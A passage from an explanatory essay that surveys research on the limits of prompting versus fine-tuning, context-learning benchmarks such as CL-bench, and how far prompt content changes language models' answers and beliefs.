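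Real models also have a small network between attention layers, and dozens of layers over which effects can build up. Petrov and colleagues still expect prompts to be much less expressive than fine-tuning. They leave open how far their limits apply to large pretrained models, and whether a prompt placed after the content, such as an instruction at the end of a long document, can do more than one placed before it.

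### One coin and two coins

Another argument for a limit also applies to models without attention. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small networks to predict coin tosses, a task simple enough for them to calculate the best possible predictions exactly. They used a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Each training sequence contained 100 tosses of a new coin, whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

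For coins chosen in this way, the best estimate of the chance of heads after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2). A well-trained network should come close to this rule. Its prompts are sequences of tosses, and each prompt narrows the network's estimate of which coin produced them.

Suppose we want the network to predict a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time. A prompt of three tails brings its estimate to 0.2, but a head on the next toss moves it to 0.33. A prompt of 98 tosses with 19 heads also brings the estimate to 0.2, and a head on the next toss moves it only to 0.21. A good prompt has to bring the estimate to the right value and make it hard to move. Since a uniform prior gives weight to every possible coin, a long enough prompt can do both.

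Genewein and colleagues limited their prompts to six tosses and tried every possible sequence, but none made the predictions as good as they could be. This is what the formula would suggest, since one head in six tosses gives an estimate of 0.25 that later tosses can still easily change. A soft prompt of six vectors succeeded on both networks, apparently by putting them into a state that would have taken far more than six ordinary tosses to produce. Most of the fine-tuning methods tested also did very well.

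Their second target was a mixture of two coins, one with a 0.2 chance of heads and the other with a 0.8 chance. Before each sequence, someone picks one of the coins at random and uses it for every toss. The table compares the ideal predictor for this task with the formula above, first without a prompt and then after the prompt of 19 heads in 98 tosses.

| New tosses so far | Ideal for two coins | Formula, no prompt | Formula, long prompt |
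|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 2 heads in 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 8 heads in 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Without a prompt, the network's predictions adjust too slowly to whichever of the two coins is being flipped. With the long prompt, it predicts the 0.2 coin well but the other coin badly. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would be no better, because it would concentrate the network's estimate of the chance of heads near 0.5, which is wrong for both coins.

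For this task, the network would need to split all its probability between these two coins, so its distribution over the possible chances of heads would need two peaks. Genewein and colleagues prove that, starting from a uniform prior, every sequence of tosses produces a distribution with a single peak. Evidence for the 0.2 coin is always evidence against the 0.8 coin. So no hard prompt of any length can make the ideal predictor perform this task, although it is easy to prompt for either coin alone. The exceptions they found need an unusual prior, such as one that already contains only two coins.

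Their proof doesn't cover soft prompts, which put a network into states that no sequence of tosses would produce. In the experiment, a soft prompt improved the predictions for the two-coin task but fell short of the ideal, and lengthening it from 6 to 25 vectors didn't close the gap. Fine-tuning all the parameters did, as did LoRA on the transformer, the only network on which they could use it. On the LSTM, two of the three methods that adjust only the layers converting tokens to vectors and back also closed the gap.

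This is the clearest case of a task that fine-tuning can teach a trained network and hard prompts can't. Training had covered coins like both of these, so the zero prior from the Bayesian version of the steering view doesn't explain the failure. The network lacked a way to represent uncertainty between the two coins. But its only tokens are heads and tails, so a prompt could give it information about the coins only through the results of tossing one, whereas a prompt for a language model can describe both coins in a sentence.

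### Prompts as programs

*Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute any function that a computer program can, if it gets the right prompt for that function. This property is called Turing completeness.

The prompt in their proof is a program, written in a small language they designed for an imaginary machine with two endless tapes of zeros and ones. Each instruction tells the machine to move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol, or halt. Five instructions are enough to flip a bit. If the symbol is 1, the first instruction jumps to the fourth, which writes a 0, and the fifth halts. Otherwise, the second writes a 1 and the third halts.

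The transformer's fixed parameters let it carry out any program in this language. It can't do so in one pass, so it writes down each step and uses the record to work out what the tapes now contain. This is a strict version of chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

Qiu and colleagues show that a transformer's parameters can supply a general ability to follow instructions while the prompt supplies the function to compute. They rule out memorisation, because the transformer is finite and there are infinitely many functions. They also rule out a prompt that lists the answers, because the prompt is finite too and has to work for inputs that nobody knew when it was written. Chollet's database of programs could include something like a Python interpreter, and this result proves that a transformer can act as one.

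Petrov and colleagues followed up their work on prefixes by studying continuous functions instead of programs. According to the summary in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a transformer with suitable parameters and a single attention head can approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another, given the right prefix, but the number of layers has to grow in proportion to the sequence length.

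Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in an appendix about Solomonoff's universal predictor, a mathematical ideal that gives some prior weight to every pattern a program could generate. Unlike the coin network, this predictor can be prompted to perform the two-coin task. The prompt is a series of increasingly long runs of tosses, each from a coin picked at random from the two. From these runs the predictor learns that there are only two coins and that one is picked again at the start of each run. When the next run starts, it predicts tosses from one of those two coins without favoring either, as the task requires. The coin network cannot learn this from any prompt, because every sequence in its training came from a single coin.

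However, the prompt has to grow as the predictions need to be more accurate or to stay accurate for longer, and nobody knows whether a short prompt would be enough. Genewein and colleagues also construct a predictor that accepts a short program describing the mixture, but they call it artificial and unrelated to the way companies train current models. Still, a sentence such as "the coin lands heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time" describes the mixture much as that program does, and a language model can at least read it. Experiments would have to show how well the model then predicts the tosses.

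### Built models and trained models

The universality proofs show that some model exists which the right prompt can turn to any task. This is compatible with the sorting and coin results, which show that a particular trained model can't be turned to a particular task. Petrov and colleagues reconcile their two papers in this way, adding that the universal models never need to change how they attend to the content. In their simplest construction, the model looks up its answer in a table that the soft vector contains. They say that models trained on ordinary text don't work like this.

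But special parameters are unnecessary if soft prompts are allowed. Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that, with probability one, a transformer with one attention layer and random parameters can approximate any reasonably smooth function as closely as desired, given a suitable soft prompt of sufficient length.

Each vector in the prompt stores one known point of the function and its value there. The vectors are chosen so that the attention scores depend on how close the queried point is to each stored point. The output is then an average of the stored values in which nearby points count most, a standard statistical method from the 1960s. For example, a prompt for the squaring function could store the points 0, 1 and 2 with their values 0, 1 and 4. If the weights fall moderately fast with distance, the estimate at 1.5 is 2.48,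 compared with the true value of 2.25. More points would bring the estimate closer.

The steering view doesn't fit this case, because the parameters are random and untrained, and everything specific to the function comes from the prompt. Genewein and colleagues saw something similar in practice. A soft prompt made an untrained transformer predict the two-coin mixture quite well for 50 tosses, the length they had optimised the prompt for, but the predictions quickly got worse after that. Soft prompting did very little for an untrained LSTM.

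Greater accuracy requires a longer prompt. For a function of one variable, Hsu and Lai's formula implies that cutting the squared error to a quarter takes a prompt about 8 times as long, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten variables, the prompt must be about 4,000 times as long. The numbers in its vectors also have to grow as the prompt gets longer. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer can learn only a limited amount of new information from a soft prompt, however long the prompt is. The two theorems probably differ in whether they allow those numbers to grow without limit, which is impossible on a real computer.

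Hard prompts are weaker, and in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove limits that apply to every standard softmax transformer. For some sets of questions, no transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers with a small error if the prompt's length is at most polynomial in the length of the answers. This is because softmax leaves less attention for the question as the prompt gets longer, so the outputs for two different questions become more alike. With a long enough prompt, a model will give nearly the same probability to a given answer for any two questions of the same length that end in the same token.

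Yu and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't contradict the result of Qiu and colleagues, who used a specially constructed transformer. One difference is that Qiu's transformer attends only to the highest-scoring tokens, so extra text can't dilute its attention. The theorem also doesn't establish the prompt length at which its limitation begins to affect a given model. Commercial models give different answers to different questions about the same long document, so for them the limitation must usually begin beyond the lengths people use.

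The language models that people use fall between the built transformers and the tiny trained ones. Genewein and colleagues cite work arguing that these models, too, are universal in principle. If so, the coin network is a poor guide to what they can do, but we can infer little from universality in principle about how often a model makes mistakes while working through a task.

### Internal states that no prompt can produce

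Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations, almost surely puts the model in a state that no prompt could produce.

A model has a limited context window and vocabulary, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Each prompt leads to one set of activations, and earlier work had shown that different prompts almost surely lead to different ones. The reachable states are therefore isolated points in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions. Adding a random vector to one of these states has zero probability of landing exactly on another. Researchers usually calculate the vector from the model's own activations instead, and Mishra and colleagues extend the proof to such vectors. Even if someone picked a vector that landed exactly on another prompt's state, the states would almost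 surely separate again at the next token.

The theorem concerns exact matches between internal states. It would hold even for a vector too small to change any word of the output, so it doesn't identify any task that prompts can't make the model perform. A prompt might bring the model very close to the changed state, or produce the same behaviour from a different state. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover quantisation, the common practice of rounding a model's numbers to save memory.

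They do count against treating demonstrations and activation steering as equivalent, an equivalence that the Bayesian account of Bigelow and colleagues might suggest. But that account's equation predicts the probabilities of a model's answers, which can match even when the underlying activations differ.

### A prompt that exists and a prompt that someone can find

All the universality results show that a suitable prompt exists, but finding it can be hard. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given transformer has a hard prompt for a given task, within a length limit, is NP-complete. Solutions to such problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This result concerns the worst case, and many useful prompts are easy to write.

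A prompt found by search may also work only on the examples used in the search. Yu and colleagues show that, to rule this out for every model and task, the number of examples must grow in proportion to the length of the prompt. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, their formula requires about 90,000 examples to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the success rate on the examples is within ten percentage points of the rate on new questions. Far fewer examples are often enough in practice, but few searches have this guarantee.

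Even for tiny models, the best prompt can be hard to guess. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) searched through every possible short prompt for more than a thousand coin-toss predictors. One predictor was trained on sequences from two coins, one with a 0.2 chance of heads and the other with a 0.7 chance, and the prompt had to make it predict tosses of the 0.7 coin. The obvious prompt is a typical sequence from that coin, with seven heads in ten tosses, which gives odds of about 340 to 1 in favour of the right coin. The best prompt of that length is ten heads in a row, which gives odds of about 276,000 to 1, but it is hard to guess without knowing that the only other coin in training seldom lands heads.

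When Wenliang and colleagues judged prompts on only a sample of the task, as people do in practice, an exhaustive search often missed the best one. A larger sample didn't always help. The harm was limited because many of the prompts were nearly equally good. But since even an exhaustive search of a few thousand prompts can miss the best one, the failure of a partial search on a language model is poor evidence that no prompt would work.

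### New tasks and new combinations

Petrov and colleagues suggest using prefix-tuning to test what a model can do. If prefix-tuning can't find a prefix that works for a task, the model probably lacks a skill the task needs. They could check this in their small models because they knew every skill the models had. The task of sorting and then adding one used two of those skills, and counting used none.

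No such list exists for a model trained on much of the internet. Genewein and colleagues accept that it may be hard to say what counts as a substantially new task at that scale, because the training distribution is known only implicitly and the models can already run sophisticated algorithms. The 40-layer model could not count, but a language model has seen counting, sorting and most other simple operations many times in training. If it can also follow written instructions for combining them, it is more like the transformer of Qiu and colleagues than like a network trained only to sort digits.

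Petrov and colleagues think that prompts can achieve a great deal when a model has what they call transferable skills, such as the building blocks of algorithms, and they expect prompts to fail where no such skills apply. For example, they predict that a model would probably fail to translate into a language it has never seen, even with many translated sentences in its prompt.

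## Can models use facts and rules that were absent from training?

The simplest way for a model to use a new fact is to copy it from the prompt, such as a harbour master's name. People usually need to do more with new information. A lawyer applies an unfamiliar statute to a case, and an engineer turns a new manual into a working procedure. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, built a benchmark called CL-bench to measure how well language models do this kind of work.

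The "CL" in CL-bench stands for "context learning", the paper's term for learning new knowledge from a prompt and applying it. The paper uses "in-context learning" only for picking up a simple task pattern from a few demonstrations. Under the neutral definition, which covers any improvement due to material in the prompt, CL-bench tests a demanding form of in-context learning.

### Writing material that training did not cover

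Domain experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks to go with them. Some contexts are invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country, including its precedents, or a new programming language. Others alter real material, for example by changing a historical event or a scientific definition. The rest are real but obscure or very recent, such as the manual for a newly released product. Experts spent about 20 hours on average on each context and its tasks. Inputs average about 10,400 tokens, and the longest is 65,000. Each input contains everything needed for the task, so the model doesn't have to search for anything.

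The experts also wrote a checklist for each task, with an average of 16.6 yes-or-no items, such as whether a figure is correct, a step is present or the format is right. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, graded the answers. A task counts as solved only if the answer passes every item, so even a model with a 95 per cent chance of passing each of 16 independent items would solve only 44 per cent of such tasks.

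Using a model as the grader could have distorted the results, especially since the grader, GPT-5.1, was also one of the models tested. Dou and colleagues also had models from two other companies grade answers, and each agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90 per cent of the time. Human annotators checked 100 of GPT-5.1's gradings and found more than 90 per cent of them accurate.

### Scores by kind of knowledge

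Dou and colleagues tested ten of the strongest models available in late 2025, all in modes that let them reason at length before answering. On average, the models solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7 per cent, and DeepSeek V3.2 did worst, with 13.2 per cent. The table gives the percentage solved in each of the benchmark's four categories.

| Category | What the context contains | Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
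|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | Specialist knowledge, such as an invented legal system | 663 | 25.3 | 18 |
| Rule system application | Formal rules, such as those of a new game | 566 | 23.7 | 17 |
| Procedural task execution | Manuals and workflows | 471 | 23.8 | 19 |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | Data or a simulated world | 199 | 18.1 | 12 |

In the first three categories, the context states the knowledge and the model has to apply it. In the fourth, the model often has to work out a pattern or law from data, and Dou and colleagues attribute the lower scores to this.

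Scores also varied a lot within categories. Every model solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks that involved looking up and applying legal provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 per cent. In the same category, most models solved fewer than 15 per cent of the tasks based on new mathematical systems. Scores also fell as contexts got longer. Most models solved between 25 and 35 per cent of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5 to 10 per cent of tasks with contexts over 32,000.

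Nobody has measured how well people do on CL-bench, so we can't tell from a score of 23.7 per cent whether models are worse than humans at learning from a document. Someone reading 60 pages about an invented legal system would probably miss some of the 16 items too.

### A drone delivery and an electron

One context is the documentation for an imaginary drone delivery system. It lists the functions that a program can call to control navigation, cargo and safety. The model must turn an operator's request into a program that uses only these functions, and must refuse anything unsafe and offer a compliant alternative. The operator wants drone D-998 to urgently deliver hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and demands that the program skip the safety checks by calling "force_launch_override", a function that does not exist.

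Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified that the documentation doesn't list this function and did not use it. It wrote an alternative program, but left out the airspace request that the documentation requires and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer passed two of the four checklist items, so it scored zero.

Gemini 3 Pro had nevertheless used information that it could only have got from the prompt, since it could not have learned in training which functions an imaginary system has. It failed to combine several facts from different parts of the documentation.

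In another task, the model must calculate the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field, using a table of the electron's positions over time as it spirals through the field. In a uniform field, the electron moves along the field at a steady speed while circling around it, and the tangent of the angle is the circling speed divided by the speed along the field. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 calculated the correct angle from the table, but failed the task because it did not justify its assumption about the field's direction or give the units of the positions.

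Scores on CL-bench therefore understate how often models use new information correctly. The angle matters far more than the units in the dispute between the supply view and the steering view.

Dou and colleagues also classified the errors in failed answers, many of which contained several. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55.3 per cent ignored something in the context, 61.5 per cent misused something in it, and 35.3 per cent broke a formatting rule. Weaker models ignored the context more often, in up to 66.3 per cent of their failures, but every model misused it in at least 60 per cent. These figures are evidence against the view that a running model knows whatever its prompt says, because the models overlooked much of what they needed even though every token in the prompt was available to attention at every step.

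### Requirements that the question leaves out

In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026), Zhong, Li and colleagues examined why models fail. GPT-5.1, at a medium reasoning setting, solved 22.55 per cent of the tasks in their tests but passed 76.01 per cent of the individual checklist items. They tried twelve existing methods for retrieving information, reorganising the context or checking the answer. None raised the share of solved tasks by more than one percentage point, which suggests that finding the relevant passage was seldom the main difficulty.

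They then divided the checklist items into two kinds. Content items test which facts the answer states, and specification items test whether it follows the rules in the context. Suppose a model has to find anomalies in a stream of numbered events, and the context requires the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" whenever a reserved number is missing. A content item would check that the model noticed the missing number, and a specification item would check that it wrote the flag. They found that 55.4 per cent of items test specifications and 22.6 per cent test content. Their two classifiers labelled the rest differently.

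GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by a single item, and 75.3 per cent of those items were specifications. Zhong and colleagues describe most failures as near-misses, which seems too strong, since those 281 tasks are only about a fifth of all the failures. The rate of 76 per cent also slightly overstates how well the model uses the context, because some items test things like tone that a model could get right without reading it.

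When asked to list a task's requirements before answering, the model covered 94.4 per cent of the specification items, though it had not seen the checklists. Most of these requirements could not be inferred from the question, so the model had to find them in the context. It solved 28.14 per cent of the tasks when it wrote an answer using its list, then checked and repaired the draft. Lists from other tasks lowered its score below the baseline, so the gain depended on what the lists contained.

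The model could evidently find most of the rules when asked for them, but it often didn't apply them when asked only for an answer. In Case A, the word "Capital:" similarly brought out a fact the model already had, but that fact was stored in the parameters, whereas these rules were in the prompt. Steering therefore matters for supplied knowledge too, because one part of a prompt can provide a rule and another can determine whether the model uses it.

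*Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for *CL-bench Life* (2026), a successor to CL-bench with 405 tasks based on everyday material such as group chats, fitness logs and bank statements. At its release, the best of ten models solved 19.3 per cent of the tasks. In one task, a user pastes in fifty chess games, mentions not being comfortable with algebraic notation, and two turns later asks which moves would have been better. All four models that Qi and colleagues tested, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, answered in algebraic notation.

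They called a checklist item explicit if the final request contained at least 60 per cent of its main words, and implicit otherwise. The four models passed 81 per cent of explicit items and 67 per cent of implicit ones. Counting shared words is a crude way to detect an unstated requirement, but the gap is consistent with the diagnosis by Zhong and colleagues.

Qi and colleagues also tried adding the same set of instructions to every task. The instructions told the model to read every relevant part of the conversation, include every item that qualifies, and show the figures behind any total. They contained no information about anyone's chess games or bank statements, yet they raised the share of tasks GPT-6-Luna solved from 12.1 per cent to 17.0 per cent. This is a nearly pure example of steering, in which the instructions got the model to make better use of facts from elsewhere in the prompt.

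### Newer models and practice with documents

Some newer models have since overtaken those in the original CL-bench results. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) reported a newer comparison in September 2026, again with GPT-5.1 as the grader. Hy4-preview solved 27.6 per cent of the tasks, Kimi K3 27.0 per cent, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T 23.9 per cent and GLM-5.2 20.9 per cent. The comparison leaves out the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it doesn't establish how well the best current models do. Newer models also don't always score much higher, since two of these four are roughly level with GPT-5.1 or below it.

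The AllSpark Team's main experiment bears more directly on what training contributes. They took 3,515 public documents, including court opinions, company filings and technical standards, and had a model rewrite them with different names, numbers and section order. A model then wrote questions about the rewritten documents, each with a checklist, and another model answered each question twice, once with the document and once without. They kept a question only if the answer written with the document met at least 60 per cent of the checklist, the answer written without it met at most 30 per cent, and the two scores differed by at least 40 points.

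This left 9,625 examples for fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller model than those in the comparison. Fine-tuning raised its CL-bench score from 13.7 to 22.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for passing more checklist items, then raised the score to 24.6 per cent. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of facts recalled from memory, fell from 20.9 to 18.7 after fine-tuning and was 20.4 after reinforcement learning.

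So the model became much better at using documents without storing more facts about the world. This skill comes from training, as the steering view holds, but it is general, and the model can apply it to different facts in every prompt. Dou and colleagues similarly write that in context learning, the model uses its own reasoning to apply new knowledge.

Part of the improvement may come from practice at this kind of test. The AllSpark Team chose documents to match 16 of CL-bench's 18 subcategories and copied its grading prompt to calculate the rewards. But fine-tuning also improved the model's results on tests that the training was not designed around. Its score on IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, rose from 57.7 to 71.7. We would expect this if missed specifications had been a large part of the problem.

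### What removing the context shows

To check that the tasks depend on their contexts, Dou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a random sample of 1,000 tasks with the contexts removed. It solved 0.9 per cent of them, compared with 23.7 per cent of the full benchmark when it had the contexts, so memorised answers can explain only about one in 26 of its successes. The *CL-bench* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the benchmark as measuring learning from context rather than recall of memorised facts. This result supports the part of that description about recall.

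A task can depend on facts in the prompt without requiring new concepts. The question about the electron's angle can't be answered without the table of positions, however well the model has learned the physics of magnetic fields. Similarly, a task in *CL-bench Life* asks for the largest recurring waste of money in four months of bank statements. No model could answer without the statements, but they probably contain no new concepts. *CL-bench Life* also reports scores near zero when the context is missing.

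The AllSpark Team demonstrate this more directly. In one of their checks, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing the document. After they rewrote the standard, the model's score without it fell almost to zero, because its memory of the original no longer matched the new names and numbers. But this kind of rewriting leaves most of a document's ideas unchanged, so a near-zero score without the document can result from changing the details of material the model has already learned.

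All-or-nothing grading makes the test even less specific. Removing the context also removes many of the rules about how to answer, and without them a model has no basis for writing "Sequence_Gap_Warning". If a task has four such rules and a model has an independent 30 per cent chance of satisfying each, it will satisfy all four less than 1 per cent of the time, even if its parameters already encode every relevant fact.

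Removing a document is a strong test when the tasks were designed to require it, as in CL-bench, but a much weaker one when the document is merely helpful. For example, *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) reports that adding a manual of procedures raised the score of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, from 34.2 to 51.8 per cent on a benchmark of 114 telecommunications tasks. The manual may have given the model steps it didn't know or reminded it of steps it could have worked out, and the scores are consistent with both.

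A sharper experiment would change one rule in a context and leave everything else in place, because removing the whole context shows only that something in it was needed. If the invented country's limit for bringing a claim changed from two years to three, a model that uses the rule should change its verdict on every claim that falls between the two limits and on no others. This is the same test as replacing the harbour master's name, but with a rule whose consequences the model has to work out.

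### Explained rules and example sentences

In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues tested something close to Petrov and colleagues' prediction about unseen languages. They gave language models a grammar book for Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with very few speakers and almost no presence online, and asked them to translate. The models did much better with the book than without it, which counts against the strongest form of the prediction.

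A grammar book contains both explanations of the language's rules and example sentences with translations. Aycock and colleagues reported in 2024 that most of the improvement in translation came from the example sentences. This weakens the original result as evidence that a model can read about a grammatical rule and then apply it. But it doesn't support the view that prompts only steer inference over existing parameters, because if a language is missing from the training data, the meanings of its words have to come from the prompt, whether through explanations or examples.

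The finding appears to conflict with CL-bench, where models did better with written rules than with patterns they had to infer from data, but the tasks are quite different. A translated sentence shows directly which words go with which meanings, and a model can reuse pieces of it in similar sentences, whereas finding the pattern in a table of an electron's positions requires calculation. Translation scores also give partial credit for a sentence that is half right, while CL-bench gives none.

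### New concepts and new combinations

People who hold the steering view also object to all of these results because invented material may only rearrange familiar ideas. Suppose a fictional country makes it an offence to ring a bell within a mile of a sleeping judge. This law was absent from every model's training data, but bells, miles, judges, sleep and offences appeared there many times. The objectors would say that the prompt only specified how to combine concepts the model already had.

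This is probably a fair description of most of CL-bench, but the choice of combination is also information. If a rule consists of five concepts in a certain order, and each could be any of 1,000 familiar ones, there are 10¹⁵ possible rules. Identifying one takes about 50 bits if all are equally likely, five times as many as the harbour master's name. The model learned the concepts in training but, as with the name, could get the combination only from the prompt.

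The objection works better against the claim that prompts can supply new concepts, though it is hard to say what a wholly new concept would be. A definition has to use words that the reader already understands, so any concept that a prompt can define is, in this sense, a combination of familiar ones. The same is true of textbooks, so if only indefinable concepts counted as new, hardly anyone would have learned one from a book. For example, a mathematics student learns that a group is a set with an operation that satisfies a few conditions. She already understood sets, operations and conditions, or could have had them explained in simpler terms, but most people would say that she has acquired a new concept.

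A stricter test would use a concept that the prompt can show only through examples. The electron task comes a little closer to this than an invented law, because the model has to infer from data something that no sentence in the prompt states. But its instructions tell the model to prefer simple equations, such as straight lines and power laws. Spiral motion in a magnetic field is also standard physics, so the model had to find the values that fit a familiar law.

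Gao and Gao's experiment comes even closer to testing a rule absent from training. Its labels depended on the third letter of a word, which the models never learned to use. But the phrase "the third letter of a word" appears in the training data of any large language model. The distinction was missing from one stage of the calculation in three fairly small models, which does not show that the models did not know it.

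CL-bench and *CL-bench Life* can't settle the matter, because they control for whether a model has the information it needs but not for whether it has the concepts. A test of concepts should ask the model to combine a new concept with an old one, or to recognise a case where the new one doesn't apply, as well as to sort new examples. Sorting alone isn't enough, because a model can often copy the label of a similar example. People should take the same test. Dou and colleagues suggest giving novices a fixed amount of time to study the material in CL-bench. Such a comparison matters even more for concepts, because a model's failure would mean little if people couldn't learn the concept from the same examples either.

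## How far does information in a prompt change what a model believes?

A model can apply the laws of a fictional country without treating the country as real. Good answers on a benchmark like CL-bench therefore don't show whether a model believes what is in its prompt. Researchers mostly define belief by behaviour, so that a model believes a claim to the extent that it acts as if the claim were true, including in situations the claim doesn't mention. This definition lets them compare the effects of putting the same information in a prompt or in the parameters.

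### When a prompt contradicts training

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues took questions with passages that answered them, and replaced the answer in each passage with a similar but wrong one. In Case E, this would mean changing "Tokyo" to "Osaka" throughout a passage about Japan. If the model then answered "Tokyo", the answer would have come from its parameters, while "Osaka" would have come from the passage. According to *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), the models in that early study strongly tended to answer from what they had learned in training.

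Wu and colleagues used the same method but varied how wrong the substituted answer was. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They multiplied figures by factors between 0.1 and 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names in three stages, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. Each model answered every question once without the document and once with it. The table covers the cases where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong.

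| Model | Kept its own answer (%) | Took the document's answer (%) | Gave neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 |

When only the document was right, the models gave the document's answer between 79 and 90 per cent of the time. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the exact rates are probably different for newer ones.

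Across the whole dataset, models followed a document less often the further its answer was from their own. For example, when asked without a document for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, although the correct figure was 30 mg. It gave the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but answered 20 mg when the document said 3, 12 or 300 mg. Models also followed the document less often when they had been confident without it. Depending on the subject, a rise of ten percentage points in the probability of the model's own answer lowered its use of the document by between 1 and 4.5 points.

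A careful reader would do the same. Suppose a document is 200 times more likely to give a particular answer if that answer is right than if it is wrong. If the reader starts with odds of 1 to 100 on the answer, the document raises them to 2 to 1, and she should accept the answer. If she starts with odds of 1 to 10,000, they rise only to 1 to 50, and she should assume the document contains an error. So a model that rejects a dose of 300 mg has still taken in the information but given it too little weight to change the answer, as we would want a doctor to do.

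Cases where a model gives the document's answer are harder to interpret. The standard prompt in these tests told the model to use the document to answer the question, so some of the models may only have been following instructions. In one test, GPT-4 followed the document less when a looser instruction invited it to use its own judgement. Adding four more documents on similar subjects also lowered the share of wrong answers that GPT-4o took from the altered document, from 58 to 38 per cent.

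Wu and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities contained useful information missing from their answers. They took a model's answers without and with the document, ranked each answer's probability against those of other answers produced the same way, and kept the answer that ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 per cent, although the model rejected correct documents more often. A model can evidently repeat a claim from its prompt while its probabilities favour a different answer, so an answer of "Osaka" is weak evidence that it believes the claim.

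### Averaging over imagined evidence

The Bayesian version of the steering view, including the belief model of Bigelow and colleagues, assumes that a model revises its probabilities at least roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this using the martingale property, a requirement that holds whatever the model's prior is. It applies to data whose order carries no information, such as tosses of a single coin. The property can be written as

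p(toss n+1 is heads | first n tosses) = p(toss n+k is heads | first n tosses)

for every k. The right-hand side is the prediction for a later toss, averaged over everything that might happen in between. Since the model has seen nothing new, imagining the tosses in between shouldn't change its prediction on average.

Take the rule from the coin experiments of Genewein and colleagues, which estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). After three heads in four tosses, the estimate is 4/6, or 0.667. If the next toss is heads, the estimate rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, it falls to 4/7. Heads has a probability of 2/3, so the average of the two is

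(2/3 × 5/7) + (1/3 × 4/7) = 14/21 = 0.667

which is where it started. Now suppose a model also starts at 0.667 but moves to 0.8 after heads and 0.6 after tails. Its average is 0.733. It has become more confident in heads by imagining a toss that never took place.

Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination" and give an example of the harm it could do. A drug company is halfway through a trial of 100 patients and asks a model to generate the results of the remaining 50, to help it decide whether to stop early. If the model violates the martingale property, the generated results will shift the estimate of how well the drug works, and the estimate may depend on the order in which the model generates them.

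Falck and colleagues gave several models 50 tosses of a coin and had each model continue the sequence many times. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent over 100 further tosses. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed to behave like a Bayesian predictor. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also both failed on short descriptions of patients with and without a symptom. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

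Long sequences are a harsh test, as the researchers acknowledge. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each toss has a 22 per cent chance of going wrong at least once in 25 tosses and a 63 per cent chance in 100. The researchers therefore relied mainly on short continuations, where the failures on bell curves and patients occurred.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail the exact test and measure the size of the failures. Their measure is the number of extra bits needed to record the data when using the model's predictions instead of ideal Bayesian ones. After 256 coin tosses, this was 0.020 bits per toss for a Qwen model with seven billion parameters and 0.011 for one with 14 billion. Recording a fair coin takes one bit per toss, so these are increases of about 2 and 1 per cent. The models' predictions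 were also closer to Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies, especially when there was little data. After a single head, a predictor that used only frequencies would be certain of another.

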